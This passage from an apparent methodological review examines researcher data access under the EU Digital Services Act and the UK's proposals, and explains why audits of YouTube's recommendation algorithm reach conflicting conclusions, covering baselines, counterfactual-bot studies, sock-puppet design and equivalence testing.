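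Article 40(12) covers what a visitor could in principle find on the platform, such as public posts. Auditors can use this data to collect a baseline or find out what a recommended video was about, but it does not include who was shown each post. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it approved the company's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The threat of further fines, which can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, gives the right of access more force than Meta's invitation to academics had.

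Article 40(4) matters most for audits of recommenders. A delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers in the main law, governs how it works. The act's eleventh recital lists examples of what researchers might request, including user profiles, engagement histories, internal documents, records of changes to moderation and the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, the company runs a randomized experiment comparing two versions of a feature on real users. A vetted researcher could therefore learn what a platform found when it tested a new ranking rule. This would be close to ideal evidence, but the company would still have chosen which experiments to run, and it may have recorded clicks and viewing time rather than the outcomes that an auditor cares about.

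In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports on a Hamburg conference where Katrin Weller, of the German social science institute GESIS, described how researchers apply for such data. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, though not necessarily in the EU, and must have no commercial interest in the work. They have to show that the data concern a systemic risk and are not available elsewhere, write plans for managing and protecting the data, and meet international security standards. The regulator in the researcher's own country can help with the application, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland, makes the decision. Comparing several platforms requires a separate application for each.

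On 16 September 2026, Weller said that regulators had not yet approved any requests under Article 40(4). Even if they have approved some since then, an audit based on the data would still be some way off. Some national regulators are only beginning to prepare researchers. Hunsky (2026), in *AKOS*, announced an introductory event that Slovenia's regulator planned for 2 December, with guidelines for researchers to follow in 2027. Article 40(4) is a reason to expect better evidence about recommenders later, but so far none of the findings in the dispute over YouTube or Facebook uses data obtained under it.

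### What counts as data

Even after researchers get approval, the company may interpret "data" more narrowly than they do. Neither the Act nor the delegated act defines it. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, examined ten submissions that companies made while the Commission was drafting the rules. Amazon and Booking.com wanted the word to cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving researchers raw data at all. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building software to log something they do not already record.

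Meta's position has some merit, since requiring companies to build whatever a researcher asks for could be expensive and might mean collecting more personal information about users. But Meta's position would also give a company that expected awkward questions a reason to record less, because nobody could obtain data the company never recorded, such as which recommendations a user scrolled past.

The platforms' data catalogues, which started to appear in November 2025, show how widely interpretations of "data" differ. Meta and Google mostly point to datasets and tools that already existed. TikTok lists mainly quantities. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, offers the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on moderation. Annabell is concerned mainly about qualitative researchers, but the definition matters just as much to quantitative auditors. Bagchi and colleagues had plenty of counts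 of news views but lacked a dated list of Meta's changes, and such a list would not count as data under a narrow definition.

Platforms also told the Commission that their data were too sensitive to entrust to researchers. According to Bruns, Weller noted that the same companies regularly sell data. The companies could reply that advertisers seldom receive one person's complete viewing history. That would justify strict security, which the rules already require, but not withholding a log of changes to the algorithm, which contains no personal information.

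### The UK's proposed intermediary

Britain has no equivalent of Article 40 in operation, and platforms have been cutting back voluntary access. Twitter ended its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. In September 2026, a taskforce set up by the public funding programme Smart Data Research UK proposed a replacement. *Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarizes the taskforce's recommendations: clearer legal guidance for researchers who scrape public pages, a standard process for data donation, and an independent body, created by law, through which researchers could obtain data that only the platforms hold.

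The intermediary that the taskforce proposes would accredit researchers and manage secure access, so that companies and research teams would not have to negotiate each project from scratch. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, writes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) that a 2025 law already gives the government powers to create a framework for researcher access. The intermediary's funding, governance and technical design are still undecided, so the taskforce wants improvements to scraping and data donation to go ahead in the meantime.

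An intermediary would address several of Wagner's complaints. The company would no longer choose its own academics or advise them on which papers to finish first. An organization that handled many requests would also gradually learn what each platform records and which questions to ask. But the data would still come from the platform, so the intermediary would need its own way to check them. It also could not randomize anyone's feed unless the law required companies to run experiments designed by outsiders as well as provide data.

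## Why studies of YouTube reached opposite conclusions

Some studies of YouTube found that it recommends more problematic videos the longer an account follows its suggestions. Others found that it pulls partisan viewers back towards the middle. Haroon and colleagues attribute such conflicts to method, because accounts with no history don't capture personalization, while records of real viewing mix the recommender's influence with people's own choices. This explains part of the disagreement, but even a realistic enough method probably wouldn't end it, because the studies compared the recommender with different things.

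The table below lists eight of the main studies. The most recent, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), used a set of experiments to test whether slanted recommendations change political opinions.

| Study | Quantity estimated | Main comparison | Who or what chose the videos | Accounts or people | Conclusion |
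|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, crawl | Chance of reaching Alt-right channels | Walks from other kinds of channel | Random clicks | Visitor with no history | Some paths through channel recommendations, almost none through videos |
| Ledwich and Zaitsev | Estimated impressions between channel types | Flow in the opposite direction | Nobody; view counts supplied the weights | Visitor with no history | Traffic flows to mainstream outlets |
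| Haroon and colleagues | Slant of recommendations and share from problematic channels | Start of the trail | Autoplay | 100,000 trained browsers | Hardly more extreme, but more problematic channels |
| Brookings experiment | Slant of recommendations | Participants with other politics | An assigned rule | 527 real accounts | Mild drift to the right for everyone |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, panel | Far-right viewing | Other points in a session | The users | 309,813 desktop users | No sign that recommendations drive it |
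| Chen and colleagues | Recommendations shown and followed | People without subscriptions to such channels | The users | 1,181 people with an extension | Mostly existing subscribers watch |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | Partisanship of videos watched | What the same person really watched next | Three fixed rules | 125 real histories, replayed | Recommender moderates |
| Liu and colleagues | Political attitudes | A balanced set of recommendations | The users, in three of four experiments | 8,883 recruited Americans | Little or no short-term effect |

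No two of the eight studies make the same comparison. In *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops*, Thorburn observes that researchers who try to make terms such as "rabbit hole" precise usually define them differently, so their results are no longer comparable.

### One account, two correct headlines

Extreme videos make up 20 per cent of what a hypothetical user watches when choosing freely. They make up 8 per cent of what YouTube recommends to that user's account and 2 per cent of what it recommends to an account with no history.

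Two auditors correctly measure the same recommendations but use different baselines. One divides 8 by 2 and reports fourfold amplification. The other divides 8 by 20 and reports that the recommender has a moderating effect, because a user who picked recommendations at random would watch 60 per cent less extreme content than before.

Their results inform different decisions. Comparing 8 with 2 shows what personalization adds, while comparing 8 with 20 addresses whether this user would be better off letting autoplay choose. Neither comparison shows what the user would watch if YouTube recommended nothing, and the example doesn't include a number for that.

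Auditors still measure what YouTube recommends to users with no history. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) audited YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Its bots opened the national news section in a browser without cookies, picked a video at random and let autoplay choose four more. They recorded YouTube's recommendations at each step but did not watch the videos.

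Many audits instead compare later recommendations with the video where the trail began, so their results depend heavily on the choice of starting video. Almost any change from a far-right rant is towards the middle, while a trail that starts with a cooking video can become more political but hardly less. A study of YouTube Shorts led by Mert Can Cakmak started with political videos and found that the algorithm tends to steer viewers towards entertainment, according to Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025). News and politics are a small part of YouTube, so even recommendations drawn at random from the whole catalogue would show some drift away from politics.

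### The search for a neutral baseline

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* measures amplification against a "neutral baseline". Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, doubt that YouTube has one. Twitter had kept 1 per cent of users on its old chronological timeline, so it could compare that timeline with the ranked one. A chronological feed of every new YouTube video would be useless. An auditor could compare YouTube's algorithm with a textbook one or with its own previous version, but there is no particular reason to call either one neutral.

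In *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023), the same three researchers propose a stricter term. They define "relative algorithmic amplification" as the change in what people are shown when one algorithm replaces another and user behaviour stays the same. An auditor who uses this definition must name the alternative algorithm. The two headlines about the invented user also turn out to describe different kinds of change. The auditor gets from 20 to 8 by changing who chooses the videos while keeping the algorithm the same, and from 2 to 8 by changing the history that the algorithm receives. Under this definition, only the second can be read as a change of algorithm, and only if "ignore this user's history" counts as the alternative.

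Holding behaviour constant is hard because people learn how a feed works and adapt to it, which took them three to six months in some experiments. Video creators adapt too. Stray and colleagues therefore want every measure of amplification to be reported with the period it covers.

### The amplification paradox

Automated audits suggested that YouTube's algorithm favoured extreme content, but studies of real users suggested that the algorithm was not what drove people to watch it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues called this the "amplification paradox". Their simulation of users who pick at random or by taste was meant to show how both findings could be true.

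Each of the 600 simulated users has a numerical utility for every video, which measures how much the user values it. The catalogue has 200 Centre videos, 125 Left, 125 Right, 75 Far Left and 75 Far Right.

The simulated recommender uses collaborative filtering, which relies on what similar users have watched. For user $i$, it finds the ten users whose viewing records are most similar and gives each unseen video $j$ the score

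$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \cos(s_i, s_k)\, s_{kj}}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \cos(s_i, s_k)},$$

where $N(i)$ is the group of ten, $s_{kj}$ is 1 if user $k$ has watched video $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the cosine measures how much two records overlap. If all ten are equally similar to the user and seven of them have watched a video, it scores 0.7.

All 600 users then spend about 60 rounds each with the recommender, choosing from 20 videos at a time according to their tastes. This gives the recommender a record of each user's choices. Afterward, the researchers replace one user's record with a single video and watch what happens over the next rounds.

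Users who pick at random get more and more Far Left and Far Right recommendations, wherever they start. If they instead pick videos with probability proportional to utility, those who start in the centre see few extreme videos and choose even fewer.

An invented list of recommendations shows why the rule matters so much. Say that three of the 20 videos are Far Right and that a centrist values each of these at a twentieth of the others. A random picker chooses a Far Right video 15 per cent of the time. The centrist chooses one with probability

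$$\frac{3 \times 0.05}{3 \times 0.05 + 17} \approx 0.009,$$

or less than 1 per cent of the time. The difference then feeds back into the recommendations. A random picker who lands on a Far Right video starts to resemble the people who like such videos, and the recommender draws on their records next. The centrist's record continues to resemble those of other centrists.

Even users with far-right tastes watched no more Far Right videos than they would have without the recommender. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that these users find too little of what they want among the recommendations, so they turn to subscriptions and other websites. This would fit the panel and extension studies, in which much of the extreme viewing began that way.

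The paradox depends partly on a change of baseline. Far Right videos make up 12.5 per cent of the simulated catalogue, but their share of recommendations reaches about 17 per cent when users start with one of them and then pick at random. An auditor who used the catalogue as the baseline would report amplification. The paper instead compares consumption with each user's tastes, and by that standard the recommender reduces extreme viewing. This second baseline is convenient in a model with 600 videos, but nobody can choose from the whole of YouTube. Without recommendations, real people would rely on search, friends and their existing subscriptions.

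*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 articles, discusses the strengths and weaknesses of simulations. Other researchers can rerun a simulation from the same conditions and change one parameter at a time, but it relies heavily on assumptions that may not match reality. The paradox paper is an existence proof, so it needs only one plausible model.

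The model assumes that each user's tastes are fixed, which limits its use for studying radicalization. The popular worry about YouTube is that a centrist might watch a few far-right videos and come to value them more, but in the model that centrist will find the hundredth such video as unappealing as the first. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adding changing preferences in future work.

### Counterfactual bots

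When Haroon and colleagues published their audit in December 2023, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, lead author of the simulation paper, praised its quality and scale. He objected, however, that its puppets lacked real users' histories and followed recommendations blindly, Iyer (2023) reports in *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm*. He also co-wrote the counterfactual-bot study, which used real users' histories and made blind following one of the behaviors it compared.

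Hosseinmardi and colleagues drew viewing histories of 120 videos each from Nielsen's desktop panel of 87,988 Americans, which covered October 2021 to December 2022. They selected 125 of these histories. Thirty-two came from people who watched almost exclusively centrist news. The other 93 came from the far-right group, with 35 from its lighter end and all 58 from its two heavier categories. The team calls these 125 "focal users", but the 93 far-right histories came from a pool of 90 people, so some people must appear more than once.

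For each history, four bots signed in to Google accounts and watched the same first 60 videos. YouTube therefore had the same evidence about all four. One of them, the control bot, went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three stopped imitating the person:

- The up-next bot always played the first video in the sidebar.
- The random-sidebar bot picked from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
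- The random-homepage bot picked from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The team repeated this two or three times for most histories and collected 1,304 viewing trajectories in all. Morosini and colleagues point out that this kind of comparison is impossible in studies of recruited users, because an auditor cannot give one person several alternative histories.

Each video received the partisanship score of its channel. Scores rise towards the right and have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the team called anything more than two standard deviations above zero far right. The outcome is a simple difference,

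$$\hat{y}_{\text{pref}} = y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{rule}},$$

which is positive when the person's real viewing was further to the right than what the rule-following bot watched.

| Rule after the shared 60 videos | Estimated gap | Confidence interval | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 |
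| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 |

All three gaps are positive, so the bot that followed recommendations watched milder videos than the real person had. The homepage was the mildest source. The gap neither grew nor shrank over the 60 steps, so there was no sign that autoplay gradually leads viewers to more extreme videos.

These figures are the constant terms of a regression that also includes the step number and how many centrist, right-wing and far-right videos were in the shared history, so they aren't simple averages across users. Each far-right video in the history adds about 0.003 to the up-next gap, so 20 more of them widen the predicted gap by 0.06, twice the constant. The 2023 preprint by Hosseinmardi and colleagues reports a small gap for centrist users, with an effect size below 0.2. Most of the moderating effect therefore comes from people who already watched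 a lot of far-right news.

Several checks support the result. The team found a similar pattern for people who watched mostly far-left content, and again when the bots for the 17 heaviest far-right histories subscribed to the channels those people visited most. The team also tested histories that ended in a burst of far-right videos, because earlier research had found that such bursts predict more far-right viewing later. If YouTube overreacted to a burst, the rule-following bots should have kept moving toward far-right videos. Instead, their far-right viewing generally fell even further below the real person's. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst signals a change in what the person wants.

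### How quickly YouTube forgets

A second experiment tested whether YouTube stops recommending far-right videos to someone who loses interest in them. Bots copied 44 far-right viewing histories and then switched to watching the videos in a centrist user's history.

Sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist's within about 30 videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. Homepage recommendations changed more slowly. If the bot had watched 30 far-right videos, the homepage average also became neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90. If it had watched 120, the average was still higher at that point.

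Sidebar recommendations depend mainly on the current video, as Homa Hosseinmardi notes in the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, so "forgetting" may be a misleading word for what happened there. A bot that plays CNN gets suggestions related to CNN, even if YouTube still stores its old history. The homepage result is the better guide to how long that history matters. Someone trying to quit might watch 30 videos in a weekend or over several months.

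### What the control bot leaves out

Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that their design removes the user's preferences from the comparison and isolates the causal effect of recommendations. They define the missing counterfactual as what someone would have watched without algorithmic recommendations. But the control bot replays what a person watched on YouTube with recommendations, some of which that person presumably clicked, so it does not supply that counterfactual. The paper's introduction describes viewing as an unobserved mixture of preferences and platform design, each influencing the other.

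The invented account from earlier shows how much this could matter. Extreme videos are 8 per cent of its recommendations and 20 per cent of what the user watches. Suppose that every video this user watches comes from a recommendation, and that the user is 2.875 times as likely to click an extreme one as any other. Then the extreme share of viewing is

$$\frac{8 \times 2.875}{8 \times 2.875 + 92} = 0.20.$$

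The recommender suggested every extreme video this user watched. A counterfactual-bot study would still find that it moderates viewing, because only 8 per cent of the videos watched by a bot clicking at random would be extreme. If YouTube instead gave the account a newcomer's recommendations, 2 per cent of them extreme, and the user's clicking habits stayed the same, about 5.5 per cent of the videos the user watched would be extreme. In this example, personalization more than triples the user's extreme viewing.

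The panel and extension studies make this extreme case unlikely, since much far-right viewing on YouTube began with subscriptions or links from other sites. But the example shows that comparing what people watch with what YouTube offers does not show how much of their viewing the recommender caused. Almost any recommender that offers some variety will look moderate compared with a user who picks the most partisan items.

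A better baseline would be an account that never sees recommendations. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a 2024 audit of Twitter that came closer to this. Its sock puppets built their networks either with or without Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions, and those that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks. This agrees with the YouTube result, although the puppets expanded their networks by a partly random rule rather than according to a real user's preferences.

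Horta Ribeiro has also described the YouTube finding in a way that the study's design fully supports. According to *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024), he wrote that people who randomly followed the algorithm would probably consume less radical content than they typically do. This claim compares two ways of using YouTube, and it can be true even if YouTube influences what people usually watch.

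The study's other weaknesses are more ordinary, and the paper acknowledges most of them. The bots watched each video for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes, and waited half as long between videos. This squeezed several months of activity into two or three days. The team doubts that the speed changed the recommendations much but cannot rule it out. The bots also replayed the histories in early 2023, after the panel had recorded them, though the team knew of no major change to YouTube in between. The findings may not hold for phones, and they apply only to YouTube after its 2019 changes, because nobody can recreate the earlier version.

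An average can hide harm to some users. If 120 of the 125 histories had a gap of +0.035 and the other five had a gap of −0.1, the mean would still be about +0.03. For those five, the recommender would have chosen videos more than a standard deviation further right than the user did. The paper partly addresses this concern by dividing users into groups, and it finds the strongest moderation among the heaviest far-right viewers.

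Most stories about radicalization, however, begin with someone moderate, unlike those viewers. The study has 32 centrist histories. If one centrist in 100 were susceptible, a sample of that size would have a 72 per cent chance of containing none. The analysis of bursts comes closest to studying people in the middle of a change, but it cannot show what started the change.

The study does still establish that, after 2019, YouTube did not generally respond to heavy far-right viewing by recommending more partisan videos than the viewer was already choosing. Earlier audits could not have shown this because none compared a person's real next choices with the recommendations an identical account received.

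### Do slanted recommendations change minds?

All of these comparisons concern videos, whereas Liu and colleagues measured people's opinions directly, using a site they built to resemble YouTube. They collected real videos and recommendations about gun control and the minimum wage, then changed which recommendations people saw.

In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about politics and returned a week later to watch a starting video. Liberals and conservatives got one that matched their views, while moderates got a liberal or conservative one at random. After each video, the site offered four more. In the balanced condition, two of the four agreed with the video the person had just watched and two disagreed. In the slanted condition, three agreed and one disagreed. People watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average, and then answered the questions again.

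The slanted recommendations affected what people watched. Liberals who received them chose a mix of videos that was 6 percentage points more liberal, and conservatives chose a mix that was 12 points less liberal. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points. People in every group also chose more videos from their own side than chance would predict, so their own preferences affected their choices too.

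Opinions hardly moved. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16 per cent of people moved one step on every five-point question. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

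The effects may have been small partly because the two groups watched such similar videos. Each participant made at most four choices, so a 12-point difference amounts to about half a video per person, and a 6-point difference to about a quarter of one. Half a video on the minimum wage is unlikely to transform someone's politics. Liu and colleagues can reply that their questions were sensitive enough to pick up some persuasion, since the starting video had a detectable effect on moderates who then got slanted recommendations.

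Their fourth experiment used a stronger treatment. It removed people's choice of videos and showed them a fixed sequence about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme with each video. The second sequence, the rabbit-hole pattern, had no detectable effect compared with the first. Whether the videos were liberal or conservative again affected moderates' views, but only a little.

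The team had to construct that rising sequence because it did not find one on YouTube. In the recommendations it collected, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones, as one would expect if the recommendations were drifting back towards the average. Artificial slant also helps with questions about the past. Auditors can no longer test YouTube as it was before 2019, but they can test experimentally how recommendations more slanted than today's affect people.

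The team recruited 8,883 participants in total. The first three experiments started with 7,851 people, but only 6,044 remained after the team removed repeat participants and those who did not engage with the site. These samples are still large for an experiment that asks people to watch videos for 20 minutes or more.

The design leaves two important gaps. The recommendations were not personalized to anyone's history, so the experiments tested slant itself rather than YouTube's response to a particular user. They also covered a single session, while people worry about the effects of months or years of viewing. The team points out that 23 minutes is long compared with the median exposure of 101 seconds in comparable experiments published in *PNAS* over the previous decade. Andrew Guess, one of the study's leaders, says in Pavlak (2025), in *Research Record*, that the results rule out even modest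 short-term effects on opinion, but that longer-term estimates would need further assumptions about how quickly persuasion fades.

A larger version of the same experiment may not be feasible. Liu and colleagues struggled to find enough suitable people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and ran into similar limits with the survey company YouGov. They warn that if recommendations polarize people by less than these experiments could detect, or polarize only a small and vulnerable group, researchers may never be able to identify the effect under controlled conditions.

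## Whether test accounts are treated like real users

Every automated audit assumes that the platform responds to a test account as it would to a person with the same history. Even the counterfactual bots, which replay real people's viewing, depend on this. YouTube may have data about the person that it lacks about the bot, or it may detect that the bot is automated.

Platforms look for automated accounts. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) ended its data collection on 11 November 2024, instead of after the January 2025 inauguration as planned, because TikTok stepped up its bot detection. Auditors notice a block like that, but if a platform instead showed suspected bots blander videos, auditors could mistake those videos for what real users see.

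Test accounts also tend to have short, simple histories. Solarova and colleagues caution that their new accounts, each with one interest, may not show how TikTok treats teenagers who have several interests and have used the app for longer. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), which tested YouTube through real users' accounts, makes a similar criticism of test accounts that watch only misinformation.

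Google can also follow people outside YouTube, because many news sites carry its trackers. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) test whether visiting news sites affects YouTube's homepage. Their signed-out puppets first watch a sports video, since the homepage offers no recommendations until a visitor has watched something. They then visit 20 news articles a day for five days and return to the homepage after each round.

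In early results from 100 puppets, recommendations moved closer to false claims listed by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but by only 0.0134 on a text-similarity scale with a maximum of 1. The team saw no such increase in a browser that blocks trackers. The measure has a weakness, since a video that debunks a claim may score as high as one that repeats it. If later results confirm the effect, even a perfect copy of someone's YouTube history would omit part of what shapes their recommendations.

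### Ninety-six recommendation trees

Haroon and colleagues left their YouTube puppets signed out and used browser cookies to keep each puppet's history, which is cheaper than using signed-in accounts. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) tested whether this and other shortcuts change an audit's results. They paid Google $8 a month for each signed-in account. At that price, accounts for the 100,000 puppets in the Haroon audit would have cost $800,000 a month.

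Each puppet watched 32 training videos and a seed video, then followed recommendations from there. The niche training videos promoted fringe positions such as flat-earth theory and averaged 25,000 views. The mainstream training videos covered the same topics from the accepted point of view and averaged 5.9 million. The seed video was also either niche, with 7,100 views, or mainstream, with 3.8 million.

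YouTube offered at least 40 recommendations with each video, so Chandio and colleagues could not explore every path through ten levels. They used five identically trained puppets per tree. One always took the top recommendation, another always took the bottom one, and the other three followed preselected paths in between. The team simultaneously ran the configurations it wanted to compare, and each puppet reached a given position within seconds of its counterpart.

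At each position, the team recorded the average view count of the recommended videos, the variety of channels and the content of the titles and descriptions. It then needed to know how much two trees would differ by chance. For this noise baseline, it compared trees from the same configuration with each other:

$$\text{effect} = \bar d_{\text{across}} - \bar d_{\text{within}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{across}}$ is the average difference between trees from two configurations and $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average difference between trees from the same one. A negative effect means that trees from different configurations happened to be more alike than supposedly identical ones.

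| What changed | Average views of recommended videos, in millions | Effect beyond noise, in millions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, with a mainstream seed | 7.15 (mainstream), 4.94 (niche) | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
| Training set, with a niche seed | 4.32 (mainstream), 1.80 (niche) | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| Seed, after mainstream training | 10.71 (mainstream), 7.78 (niche) | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
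| Seed, after niche training | 4.93 (mainstream), 1.72 (niche) | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Watch history | 12.34 (cleared), 8.47 (kept) | 2.65 | 1.82 to 3.46 |
| Account | 9.20 (signed in), 7.72 (cookies only) | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
| Share of each video watched | 7.69 (100%), 7.84 (50%) | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
| Share of each video watched | 12.13 (50%), 9.55 (25%) | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 |
| Share of each video watched | 14.11 (25%), 13.59 (10%) | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 |
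| Depth in the tree | 13.73 (level 1), 5.97 (level 10) | 5.86 | 5.04 to 6.67 |

The baseline affects the results. Videos recommended to signed-in puppets averaged about 1.5 million more views than those recommended to cookie profiles, but trees from the same configuration differed from each other by almost as much, so the estimated effect was close to zero.

Running both configurations at the same time matters too. Two of the experiments included puppets that watched half of each video, with the same training set and seed. Their recommendations averaged 7.84 million views in one experiment and 12.13 million in the other. The 4.3 million gap is larger than any effect of the seed or the training set. An auditor who ran one configuration in March and the other in April could easily mistake a change in YouTube's catalogue for an effect of the configuration.

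### One video against thirty-two

Changing the seed moved the average view count by 1.51 or 2.87 million beyond noise, depending on the training set. Changing all 32 training videos moved it by 0.84 or 1.82 million. Chandio and colleagues attribute the seed's larger effect to recency bias, meaning the latest video a puppet watches can outweigh a long history. The drop in views between the first and tenth levels also suggests that recommendations depend heavily on what a puppet has just watched.

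The evidence for recency bias is good, but the comparison slightly favored the seed videos over the training sets. An earlier version of the paper, *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems* (2023), describes the niche seed as a political video on illegal immigration. The mainstream seed was about Will Smith slapping Chris Rock at the Oscars. Changing the seed therefore changed the subject, while changing the training set mostly changed the popularity of the videos and which side they took. The seed also didn't always have the larger effect, because the larger training-set effect exceeds the smaller seed effect. With only one seed of each kind, nobody can say how typical these two were.

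The trees also consist of sidebar recommendations. In tests by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, these lost traces of old viewing faster than homepage recommendations did, so an audit of the homepage should find less recency bias.

After niche training, puppets that started from the niche seed got recommendations from a narrower range of channels than those that started from the mainstream one, a pattern that looks like a rabbit hole. The difference was 0.28 bits of entropy, a measure of variety, and it disappeared after mainstream training. Chandio and colleagues offer a less alarming explanation: few creators make videos about such niche topics.

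Recency bias could help explain why Haroon and colleagues found a rightward lean on YouTube while an audit with 360 signed-in bots found a leftward one. Chandio and colleagues note that these audits differed in how they maintained accounts, how much of each video they watched and how they chose seeds, and write that each choice can significantly influence the results. Their experiments support this for seeds and for clearing an account's history, but not for watch time or for using cookies instead of an account.

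### The dispute over signing in

Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between signed-in accounts and cookie profiles on any of their three measures, and concluded that a browser that keeps YouTube's cookies is as good as an account. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their own tests. They report that signed-in and signed-out browsing differed in how closely the recommendations resembled what the bot had watched, although their main article gives no figures for the difference.

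Older evidence from Google Search suggests that signing in to an account can increase personalization beyond the effect of cookies. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) compared users' search results with those of a user who had no cookies. The results differed most for signed-in users and less for signed-out users with cookies. Search and video recommendations are separate systems, so the same may not be true of YouTube.

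The two YouTube findings may both be correct, because the teams measured different things. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how closely recommendations related to the videos a puppet had watched, while Chandio and colleagues compared recommendations with other recommendations. Suppose 8 of the 40 videos recommended to a signed-in puppet relate to its history, against 4 of 40 for a cookie profile. By Hosseinmardi and colleagues' measure, the cookie profile's recommendations are half as closely related to its history. Yet the two sets might have the same average view count, and the combined text of their descriptions would differ only a little.

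Session length could also matter. Each puppet in the Chandio study watched 32 training videos, a seed video and up to ten levels of recommendations. The counterfactual bots watched 120 videos over two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues warn that an interruption or browser reset can erase a signed-out bot's history during a long session, whereas a Google account keeps it. Cookies might therefore be enough for an afternoon's audit but not for a longer one.

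The Chandio test also used conditions that would make a difference hard to detect. All its puppets had mainstream training and a mainstream seed. With that seed, even switching between the mainstream and niche training sets had no significant effect on the content of recommendations. If history matters little under those conditions, recommendations will look much the same however well the system retains it. Repeating the comparison with niche training, or on the homepage, would be a more demanding test.

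The signed-in accounts may not have been typical either. Chandio and colleagues bought them through Google Workspace, a subscription intended mainly for organizations, and used them while they were new. YouTube might treat a personal account with ten years of viewing history differently. In March 2026, Chouaki and colleagues still listed comparing signed-in and anonymous puppets as future work.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

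A significance test measures how hard the data are to reconcile with an effect of zero. If the result is not significant, the effect may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. The confidence interval helps to distinguish these cases because it shows which effects remain plausible.

The interval for the difference between signed-in accounts and cookie profiles runs from −0.90 to 0.99 million views. That range includes 0.84 million, the effect of replacing the entire training set when the seed was mainstream, so the experiment can't rule out that signing in matters as much as whether a puppet has watched flat-earth videos or videos debunking them. The other two measures have the same problem. The interval for channel variety extends to 0.31 bits, more than the largest seed effect, and the interval for content extends to −0.06, the same as two of the effects the team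 counted as significant.

In the experiment, clearing a signed-in account's history had an effect of 2.65 million views, well outside the interval for cookies. If cookie profiles had lost their history completely, the test would probably have shown it. This is fairly good evidence that YouTube personalizes recommendations for signed-out viewers, but it doesn't show that YouTube does so as much as for signed-in ones.

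The case for watching only part of each video is weaker. Chandio and colleagues compared watching 100 per cent with 50, 50 with 25, and 25 with 10, but never 100 with 10. A difference of 0.25 million views at each step would fit all three intervals and could add up to about 0.75 million. The interval for the middle step is more than 5 million views wide, so that comparison provides very little evidence. The team suspects that YouTube counts a view after about 30 seconds, which is a tenth of a five-minute video. That would explain why a partial view might be enough.

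To show that two methods are interchangeable, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor chooses a margin $\delta$ in advance, the largest difference that would not matter for the audit, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference $\Delta$ is at least that large:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta.$$

In the usual version, the methods pass if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. A small, noisy experiment produces a wide interval, so the methods fail. This reverses the incentive of an ordinary significance test, in which an auditor who hopes to find no difference benefits from collecting little data.

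Assuming roughly normal errors, the 90 per cent interval for the effect of signing in would run from about −0.75 to 0.84 million views. Cookie profiles would count as equivalent to signed-in accounts only if the auditor considered a difference of 0.84 million views negligible. That may be reasonable in a study of whether YouTube favours hits with tens of millions of views, but not in a study of whether a history of watching flat-earth videos changes what people see, because that effect might be no larger than the difference being ignored.

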